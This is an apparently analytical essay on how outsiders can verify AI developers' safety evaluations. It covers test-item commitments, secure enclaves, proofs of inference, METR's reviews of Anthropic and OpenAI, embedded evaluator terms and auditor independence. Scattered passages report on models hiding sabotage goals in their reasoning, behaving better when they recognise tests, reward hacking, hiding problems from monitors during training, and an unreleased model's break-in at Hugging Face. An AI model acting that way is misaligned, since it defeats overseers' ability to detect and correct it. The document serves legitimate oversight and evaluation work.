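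If the auditor finds no grading errors in a sample of 60 items, the true error rate is probably below 5%. That is reassuring if the model's reported failure rate is 30%, but much less so if it is 2%. If 1% of grades were wrong, a sample of 60 would include an error only 45% of the time, and the auditor would need about 300 items for a 95% chance of finding one.

Random checks are weakest when a grader misses only a few serious failures. If a grader misses 3 of the 10 real failures in a test with 500 answers, an auditor who rechecks 60 answers at random has only about a 32% chance of including any of the 3 mistakes. The auditor would have to recheck about 315 answers for a 95% chance.

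Running a second, stricter grader on every answer would be better. The auditor could then read the answers that the two graders scored differently, plus a random sample of the rest in case both had made the same mistake.

### What a commitment leaves unproved

A commitment can't show that the developer chose the right items. The auditor can use a random sample to estimate how many of the committed items are easy or blatant, but not to find out what the developer left out. A biology test made up only of textbook questions could pass every check. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) describes results on a private benchmark as "information-free in a vacuum" and suggests that developers also prove facts about the dataset.

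Committing to the items also doesn't prove that the developer tested the model it released, or that it didn't train the model on those items. The developer could still run the test five times and publish the best result, because the fingerprint of the items is the same each time.

Other methods cover some of these gaps. The table lists whether each one can expose or prevent four common faults.

| Method | Bad items or grades | Training on the items | Testing a model other than the released one | Discarding bad runs |
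|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment with random checks | Yes, if they are common | No | No | No |
| Test set held by a third party | Depends on the holder | Partly | No | Yes, if the holder runs every test |
| Release of retired items | Yes for items, but late | No | No | No |
| Rerun by an outsider | Often | No | Only with access to the released version | Partly, by adding a fresh run |
| Secure hardware | No | Yes, for a third party's items | Only with a fingerprint of the model | Yes, if the evaluator approves every run |
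| Proof of which model answered | No | No | Yes | No |

### Letting someone else hold the test set

If a third party writes and holds the items, the developer can't choose easy ones or drop those its model did badly on. ISED considers impartial organisations well suited to this role. The holder can also publish some items and keep similar ones private. If a model then scores 90% on the public items and 70% on the private ones, it has probably memorised some of the public ones.

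MLCommons, an AI engineering consortium, keeps private test items for its AILuminate safety benchmark. Singapore's AI Safety Institute has a private set of prompts designed to elicit content that is harmful in Singapore's context.

But when an outsider tests a model through the developer's servers, the developer normally receives the prompts in plain text. A contract can forbid the developer to keep them, but the outsider has to trust that none end up in later training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models. Someone must also pay for new items as old ones leak or become too easy. An outside holder can write a poor test too, so it should be willing to let others check a sample of its items.

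### Releasing old items

A developer can publish a test set once it stops using it, so that anyone can look for bad questions. If the developer had committed to the items beforehand, readers could also confirm that the published items were the ones it used. OpenAI could publish the two saturated prompt-injection tests it dropped.

The main drawback of publishing a test set only after it is retired is delay, because the developer may have replaced the tested model by then. Some items also remain dangerous after the test is retired. If the developer's current test is similar, releasing the old one could help others generate training data that makes the current one less useful.

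Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, proposed publishing a test's questions but only hashes of the answers, so that anyone could run a test on a sensitive subject without being given the answers. This works for short, exact answers but wouldn't work for a laboratory protocol, because a correct answer in slightly different words would have a different hash.

### Rerunning the developer's test

An outsider who reruns a test can find mistakes that are hard to spot on paper, such as a wrong setting or a score that depends heavily on the wording of a prompt. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, reports that assessors usually rerun a test only when its result raises concerns, such as when it is surprising or close to a threshold.

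An exact rerun may require a nearly identical version of the model, the original prompts and the full grading rules, some of which developers may regard as trade secrets. It also takes time and computing power. Because models' answers vary, a small difference between two runs doesn't prove that either was wrong.

SecureBio's retest of o3 and its predecessor o1 found a difference that OpenAI's own test had not shown. OpenAI had given both models a multiple-choice version of SecureBio's virology test with one correct answer per question, and both scored 59%. SecureBio later used a harder format in which the model had to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI's format may have been too easy to show the improvement. An exact rerun would probably have confirmed the 59% and missed this problem, so outsiders should be free to change a test as well as repeat it.

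### Testing inside secure hardware

Secure hardware lets an outsider test a model without showing the developer the test items or receiving a copy of the model. The test runs in an enclave, a protected computing environment that encrypts everything in its memory. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, and the chip uses it to sign a fingerprint of the software it runs. Both sides check the signature before they send anything. The developer then loads the model, the evaluator loads the test items, and the enclave returns the scores and shuts down.

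Trask and colleagues used this method to test Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on some of MLCommons' private AILuminate items and on the Singapore institute's private prompts. They reported that it added less than 5% to the computing required. The test went well beyond a 2024 pilot with the UK institute and Anthropic, which used GPT-2, a very old model, and a five-row sample of a dataset. But Flash Lite is one of Google's smaller models, and a leading model would need many more chips.

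The evaluator must still trust that the chip maker and the cloud provider won't work together to see the test items. In this pilot, Google supplied both the model and the cloud service, so the company that could have benefited from seeing the items also ran the computers. The evaluators therefore relied mainly on the chip makers.

An enclave also doesn't improve a bad test. If it returns only overall scores, as in the design Trask and colleagues describe, it can make grading errors harder to find because the evaluator can't reread individual answers.

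### Proving which model answered

An outside evaluator normally can't tell whether the model it tested is the one customers use. Anthropic released a prototype called FlashProve in November 2026 that could help. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Each answer then comes with a mathematical guarantee that the fingerprinted model produced it. Anthropic calls this a cryptographic proof of inference in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). Constantin reports in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026) that the weights stay secret.

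Anthropic tested FlashProve on Meta's open model Llama 4 Maverick. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that one H100 chip can prove about 110 tokens a second, and that anyone can check a proof in about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. According to Constantin, only one other system had produced proofs for Maverick, and it took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve takes about 9 seconds for the same number when it handles requests in batches.

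Producing the proofs still takes 72 to 94 times as much chip time as running the model normally. This is practical for a small test: a refusal test with 500 requests of 1,024 tokens each would take one chip less than an hour and a half. At the same speed, a hacking test with a budget of 100 million tokens would take about ten and a half days. FlashProve also can't yet handle such a test properly because it limits each request to 1,024 tokens (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*).

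The guarantee also has gaps. Anthropic wrote computer-checked proofs of the main security properties, but Pogorelec reports that the company doesn't promise that the technical paper, the proved protocol and the running code all match. Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress".

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes an audit in which the company sees the audit data before committing to its model. In a safety test, that order would let a developer train the model on a third party's items, so the developer should commit to the model before the evaluator reveals any of them.

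Even a valid proof identifies only the weights, not the safeguards around them. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model. If their weights are identical, such a proof couldn't show which one an evaluator had tested.

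## What have outside reviewers found, and on what terms did they work?

To judge whether a developer's whole argument about risk is sound, an outsider has to read it together with the private evidence behind it, because checking a sample of test items can't show this. METR has been doing this with Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, and in November 2026 it published an assessment based on eleven weeks of work inside the company. OpenAI has since agreed to let staff from four outside groups work there as embedded evaluators. How much the public learns from this work depends on what the evaluators can see and what the developer can keep out of their reports.

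### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR agreed with Anthropic's overall risk rating in all five reviews below, but its criticism of the supporting arguments became much sharper after the first.

| Published | Anthropic's claim | What METR saw | METR's verdict | Limits on what the public could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low | Unredacted report, internal documents, staff interviews | Agreed, with three significant objections | Anthropic redacted small parts of its report; METR couldn't publish some of its answers |
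| March 2026 | Sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 is very low | Unredacted report and other material | Agreed, but found several supporting claims weak | Anthropic redacted parts of its report |
| May 2026 | Catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research is very low | The report and non-public material | Agreed, but found the report's evidence inadequate | Much of the evidence was never public |
| October 2026 | Catastrophic risk from misaligned models is low | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Agreed, but found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but redacted nothing |
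| November 2026 | Catastrophic risk from automated research is low | Private report and extensive internal data | Agreed, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold | Anthropic could redact any non-public information |

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers the risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a critique by Anthropic's own stress-testing team and sample data from its alignment tests. METR also interviewed key employees and asked whether anyone had blown the whistle on the report or its evidence. It sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions it expected its verdict to depend on. METR had to trust Anthropic to answer honestly, and because METR couldn't publish the answers, readers have to trust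 METR's reading of them.

Anthropic and METR disagreed mainly about hidden reasoning. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, so any plan for sabotage would probably show up in what it wrote. METR replied that a model might act on a bad goal without stating it, and that Anthropic's tests wouldn't necessarily detect this. METR still considered sabotage unlikely, given its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

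Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the company's redactions, which covered topics such as how it trains models and filters training data. METR found them small and, on balance, justified. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred, which assured readers that nothing else had been cut.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed 3 and 9, because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems in its report and answered others in conversation. This improved the report, but a reader who sees only the final versions can't tell how weak the first attempt was. METR later addressed this well by publishing two reviews in both March and May 2026, one of the report as it first received it and one of a revised version. It recommended that readers use the review of the original.

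METR's main concern in March was that Anthropic's alignment tests might not be sensitive enough. The model might have behaved better because it recognised the tests. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more.

In May, METR judged that Anthropic's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected to the flawed staff survey and said the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. It investigated this possibility later that year.

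The May review also shows why the number of redactions is a poor measure of openness. METR noted that Anthropic hadn't asked it to comment on any specific redactions, yet the section relied heavily on private test suites, internal monitoring and survey data. Anthropic didn't need to redact evidence it had left out of the report, and METR did not review whether leaving it out was appropriate.

### Agreement for other reasons

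The October 2026 review was the lightest, with METR working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). METR agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

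METR has often agreed with Anthropic for reasons other than Anthropic's argument. In March, it was reassured partly because the public had used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. In May, it relied on its own tests and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. These are reasonable grounds for judging a particular model, but they may not apply to the next one. The argument from limited abilities could fail for a more capable model, and a model has no record of public use before its release. A headline that METR "agrees with Anthropic" leaves out the most important finding for future models, that the company's own evidence was not enough.

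Anthropic's right to veto the October review is a separate problem. Suppose a reviewer endorses 90% of sound safety claims and 30% of unsound ones. Given 100 of each, it would endorse 120 claims, 90 of them (75%) sound. If the developer vetoed every unfavourable review, each published endorsement would still be 75% likely to be right, but readers would see 120 endorsements and none of the 80 rejections. They would probably conclude that the developer's claims are more reliable than they are.

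Anthropic let METR publish a harsh review, so it clearly doesn't veto all criticism. Jurkovic and colleagues report making only minor changes after Anthropic's feedback and none to their conclusions. They could also say that examples they couldn't include in the public report had led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers can't check those examples, but they now have a reason to trust the monitoring less.

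### The edit OpenAI requested

In 2025, METR reviewed OpenAI's safety testing of gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone, including criminals, can download and retrain. Because of that risk, OpenAI trained a version to be dangerous and measured how much its abilities increased. METR reviewed the method but didn't assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release it. Under OpenAI's guidelines, a recommendation was in scope only if OpenAI could carry it out within 14 business days using data it could obtain.

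METR made 17 recommendations, 6 of them urgent. OpenAI counted 9 as adopted, while METR counted 8. The changes improved the testing. For example, OpenAI fixed a biology test that had overstated models' abilities and reran all the models on it. It also trained the model on biology data that more closely resembled that test.

OpenAI only partly addressed METR's urgent request for clear criteria for rating a model "High" risk, answering that it judges the evidence as a whole. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It didn't share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them, so outsiders still couldn't check its ratings against them.

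METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication. OpenAI requested one material edit, which concerned these same criteria. It asked METR to remove a mention of differences between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier draft, because it considers drafts confidential. METR complied, disclosed the edit in a footnote, and wrote that its conclusions hadn't changed.

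The differences may have been harmless, since authors revise drafts for many reasons. But COMPare found undeclared outcomes in medical trials by comparing early plans with the published papers. A confidentiality rule that covers all drafts prevents outsiders from making the same comparison for an AI safety test. Readers can at least learn from METR's footnote that there was a difference.

### Short tests of finished models

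Outside reviewers' time is often as limited as their access. METR, for example, had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) states that until recently, outsiders often got only the final version of a model, shortly before its release.

More days with the same version would let testers try harder to draw out its abilities, but they still couldn't see what the model did during training or inside the company. Apollo Research argues that tests of the final version could not have caught problems like the one behind the break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Some dangers also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where staff use the model, and an outsider who receives only the model can't test those procedures.

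METR took a broader approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment window was only a month, from February 16 to March 16. According to METR's description of the terms in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies let METR test internal models and read their reasoning. METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies could approve or refuse the disclosure of non-public evidence but had no editorial control over the public report. METR stated that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

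### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's longest investigation examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The usual tests could no longer measure this because, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes, Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had saturated.

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people, or a little over half a year of one person's work. The staff held about 15 interviews. Anthropic didn't pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

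The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on staffing and the computing power used in training, employee surveys, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. It did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. The benchmark estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the data, and it falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for that lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned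 to benchmarks than its rivals'.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled and the causes simply add up, progress without AI's contribution would be about 1.2 times the old pace. METR was much more confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change.

News coverage left out much of this caution. AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimate applied only to well-specified tasks and had a wide range.

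### What readers can infer from a redacted assessment

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's post, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the purpose was to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted information. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

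Readers can therefore be fairly confident that the conclusions are METR's own. The redactions also don't seem to have been simply an attempt to avoid embarrassment. Brinsa reports that METR was able to publish the 1.97 figure that made Anthropic's "less than a factor of 2" look misleading. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration. A finding that goes against the investigators' expectations is somewhat more credible, because they had less reason to look for it.

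The redacted evidence probably doesn't settle the question. METR's overall range of about 1.3 to 3 is no narrower than the 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 on its public benchmark estimate. The two ranges don't measure quite the same thing, but METR could have given a narrower range if the redacted evidence had clearly supported one answer. METR also writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

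Readers can't check how METR weighed that evidence, and for some conclusions they can see almost none of the support. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year, which may be its most worrying finding. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't check the reasoning for mistakes, and those who accept the finding are relying on METR's reputation.

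*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) gives a deeper reason to object. Auditing works when a company makes a standard claim and the auditor has an agreed method for checking it. Researchers have no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies rarely make claims that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. An evaluator who approves a company's claim is therefore mostly giving an opinion, and other researchers can improve on it only if they can see its basis. Cotra works at METR but wrote this in a personal capacity in September, before METR published its assessment.

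Anthropic has a fair case for some secrecy, because details of how it trains models could help rivals move faster, which many safety researchers also want to avoid. It could compromise by redacting the methods but publishing more of the resulting measurements. METR had much deeper access for its assessment than for its October review, but the assessment also contained far more redactions. This trade-off will probably recur, because the more an evaluator learns inside a company, the more of its evidence the company will consider secret.

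### Anthropic's and OpenAI's new terms

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Under the pledge, which Gyges (2026) quotes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the evaluators' job is to verify safety practices, report incidents and help assess training as well as finished models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise the same month.

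Anthropic set out its terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). It gave six METR staff employee-like access and gave up any veto over their reports, though it can still require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. METR did its October review under the older terms, and most of its eleven weeks at Anthropic came before the announcement, so neither is a fair test of the new arrangement.

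On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four groups. The table draws on the evaluators' own announcements and on Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes OpenAI's description of each project.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
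| Goodfire | A model's internal workings during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its monitors may have missed | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI's private tests of its models' alignment | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |

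In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores on its own attempts. METR will see samples of the model's attempts and of the monitoring records from the training run. These samples could reveal problems that disappeared, or that the model learned to hide, before training ended. METR and OpenAI also have a preliminary agreement for METR to test OpenAI's monitors.

Goodfire's project is the least like an audit. Its researchers will study what happens inside a model, and OpenAI will use their findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The project may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public will learn less from it about whether OpenAI's claims are true.

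In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research stresses its right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect those conclusions.

A stricter rule applies to what employees tell Apollo. If an engineer mentioned that a safety monitor was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo could publish this only if it established the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirmed it. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions. The rule has some merit, because an employee may be wrong or know only part of the story. But it gives OpenAI control over the unfavourable facts that are hardest to document.

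### What Transluce could learn about OpenAI's private tests

Outsiders checking developers' claims about model behaviour have usually run their own tests, so they have learned little about the quality of the developers' private ones. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine OpenAI's private tests. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's six-week project, starting in early December 2026, to find out how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task properly).

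Transluce will be able to read selected tests, many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. It can also use some of its own tools and tests on a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. It can read these models' raw chain of thought, the unedited reasoning a model writes before it answers.

With this access, Transluce could find faults that readers of a system card cannot detect. It can read the items in a deception test to see whether they are all blatant cases, and regrade transcripts to estimate what share of real failures OpenAI's grader catches. It can also search the model's raw reasoning for signs that it recognised a test. If Transluce's own tests reveal deception that OpenAI's tests missed, readers will have direct evidence of a gap in OpenAI's testing.

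Six weeks is enough to find common faults. To be reasonably sure of seeing a failure that occurs once in 200 transcripts, a reviewer has to read about 600. At 15 minutes each, that takes 150 hours, or almost four working weeks for one person. For a failure that occurs once in 10,000, the reading would take nearly 190 working weeks. To find failures that rare, Transluce would have to use software to pick out suspicious transcripts, and the software may miss some of the same failures as the original grader.

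OpenAI also controls much of what Transluce sees. Transluce can review only "select" tests, so it may never see a poor one that OpenAI leaves out. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce has promised to list in its report what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. The list will help readers see where evidence is missing, though it can't cover tests that Transluce didn't know to ask for.

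The most serious restriction is that Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. These can be more capable than anything OpenAI sells, and the model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests catch nearly all deception in a released model but miss much of it in a newer, internal one, it could publish only the first finding. A good result for released models therefore may not hold for the ones OpenAI's staff are using.

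The complete, unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes over access or redactions. This is better than sending them only to the team whose tests Transluce criticised. The committee could require changes without the public hearing about them, but the public would have to trust it to do so.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, and neither it nor its staff will accept payment for the pilot. OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide equipment and temporary workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It can also request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, which could cover most of what anyone would learn inside the company. Transluce can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully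 affected its conclusions.

Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they haven't settled the details.

### Is this employee-like access?

Critics say these pilots fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the evaluators have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them.

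These limits matter because an outsider often doesn't know what to ask. Von Arx says interviews help evaluators find their blind spots. Slack messages could do the same by showing what worries employees when they aren't preparing an answer for an evaluator. An employee who wants to report a problem may also stay silent if the evaluator has to tell the company first.

OpenAI replied to NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and can use a formal process to get statements from OpenAI about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the evaluators were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

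OpenAI's reply is a reasonable defence of starting with a pilot, but it doesn't show that the company has kept its promise. Transluce, which has good reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, writes that its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and considers all four groups good choices, but concludes that the pilots don't meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI instead presented them as fulfilling different voluntary commitments, made to the White House.

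Anthropic has come closer to employee-like access, at least on paper, but critics doubt its arrangement too. Before Anthropic announced the detailed terms, Gyges argued that METR had too few staff to be a meaningful check on the company and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. The staffing objection is hard to dismiss, because even six people working full-time can follow only a small part of what a large AI company does and will have to choose which of its claims to leave unchecked.

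## Who should choose, pay and protect the auditor?

An outside evaluator that relies on a developer for money, access or future work has a reason to go easy on it, even if its staff are honest. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from an experiment in India in which researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors of factory pollution.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the usual system, the factory chooses and pays a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. On paper, the system had safeguards, such as limiting an audit firm to three years in a row with the same factory and allowing the regulator to withdraw a firm's certification for false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit,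 while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably weren't taking all the readings they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe how they worked with the regulator to change this system for a random half of 473 plants. The reform ran for two years and had four parts:

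1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the auditors' readings. An auditor who invented ten readings therefore had about an 89% chance that a college would recheck at least one of them (1 − 0.8¹⁰).
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the rechecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter earned 35,000.

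Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked plants that were still under the usual system. In the table, "just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

| Measure | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Plants whose particle pollution auditors put just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Plants whose particle pollution rechecks put just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
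| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles, but rechecks found that 59% did. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though the gap between 39% and 14% suggests that some auditors were still making up readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations under the reformed one, so better auditors can't explain the improvement.

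Average pollution from the plants also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, though the estimate drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the most extreme readings are capped. Almost all of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because honest audits changed behaviour where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was only slightly over.

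The experiment can't show how much each part of the reform contributed, because the treated plants got them as a package. Accuracy pay is a partial exception, since it started a year later. Reported pollution at the treated plants had been falling, but it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants just as the new pay began. This suggests that accuracy pay helped, although something else could have changed at the same time. Tentative evidence suggests that rechecks also mattered, because auditors reported more accurately at plants under the usual system after a college had rechecked one of their clients.

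Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. If a central fund pays the auditor but the plant still chooses who it is, the plant can look for a lenient one. If auditors earn more but nobody rechecks their work, they can keep the extra money and still invent the readings. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but it is a good reason not to expect the full benefit from copying only one part.

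### Credit ratings before 2008

Client-paid verification has also failed on a much larger scale. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold bundles of loans usually chose and paid the agencies that rated them. The agencies gave top ratings to many bundles that later lost much of their value.

Duflo and colleagues cite a study of one rating agency whose internal surveillance team judged these products more accurately than the team that issued the ratings. The difference between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. The agency evidently employed people who could have produced better ratings. Another study compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

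In 2008, rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to require payment upfront, which gave them less reason to promise a good rating to win the fee. The Dodd-Frank Act later restricted the other services they could sell to clients they rated. But the seller could still choose and pay its own rating agency.

Reform of company accounting stopped at a similar point. A 2002 US law created a body that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Three former heads of the US financial regulator also wanted to require companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no market where an enacted reform had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

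### How AI evaluators depend on developers

AI developers also choose their evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims rely entirely on tests by the developers or by assessors they select. This is slightly exaggerated because government institutes also test models, but they usually need the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased one.

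Who chooses the evaluator matters even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose three evaluators would each approve 95% of safe models, but would approve 20%, 50% and 80% of unsafe ones. If an outside body picks one of them at random, a reader who was 50% confident that a model is safe should become 66% confident after an approval. If the developer picks the most lenient evaluator, the reader's confidence should rise only to 54%. Evaluators who want more work would also gradually learn that being lenient helps them get it.

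Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's embedded evaluators, generally charges developers a market rate. It does not accept pay that depends on its findings, takes no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and removes staff with a financial interest in a developer from evaluations of that developer. These sensible rules address the crudest problem in Gujarat, where a plant could make payment conditional on the report. They can't stop an evaluator from worrying that it will lose the next contract if its report is harsh.

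METR and Transluce avoid that worry by taking no fees from the developers they are embedded in. But both still rely on developers for free computing or model use, and for permission to see unreleased models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. An embedded evaluator can meet the financial part of this standard but can hardly avoid depending on the company for access.

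Secure funding doesn't guarantee access either. The UK AI Security Institute is government-funded, yet it was reportedly left out of pre-release testing of Claude Mythos 5.1 soon after its report on Mythos 5. Whatever the reason, other evaluators could reasonably fear losing access after publishing unfavorable findings.

Longer agreements would reduce this fear. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) judges independence by who controls the computing power, data, funding and model access, and recommends written access terms that last several years. An evaluator with three years of guaranteed access could publish a harsh report in the first year without risking its access in the second. The paper applies this standard to Kenya's part in a joint testing exercise and finds neither the length of access nor the renewal terms in the public record.

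### Job moves and AEF-1

People often move between AI companies and the groups that evaluate them. For example, MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that Miles Brundage, who leads the auditing institute AVERI, previously led policy research at OpenAI. Former employees know how a developer works and where to look for problems. However, they may have friends at the company, and an evaluator who hopes to work there has a reason to please it.

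AEF-1 is a set of minimum conditions for independent AI evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. It requires that a developer have no organisational or financial control over its evaluator, and that the evaluator disclose relevant conflicts of interest. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) dates AEF-1 to 2025 and lists Conrad Stosz, Charles Foster and Samira Nedungadi among the standard's authors. They work at Transluce, METR and SecureBio, so evaluators largely wrote these rules for themselves.

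Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that the checklist's question about staff covers only those who "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor, so it misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. One member of METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic while METR was assessing the company, and METR still answered "No" to this question. The answer was accurate, and Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own disclosures, which went beyond what the checklist required. A stricter rule would have kept that person off the assessment until the talks ended.

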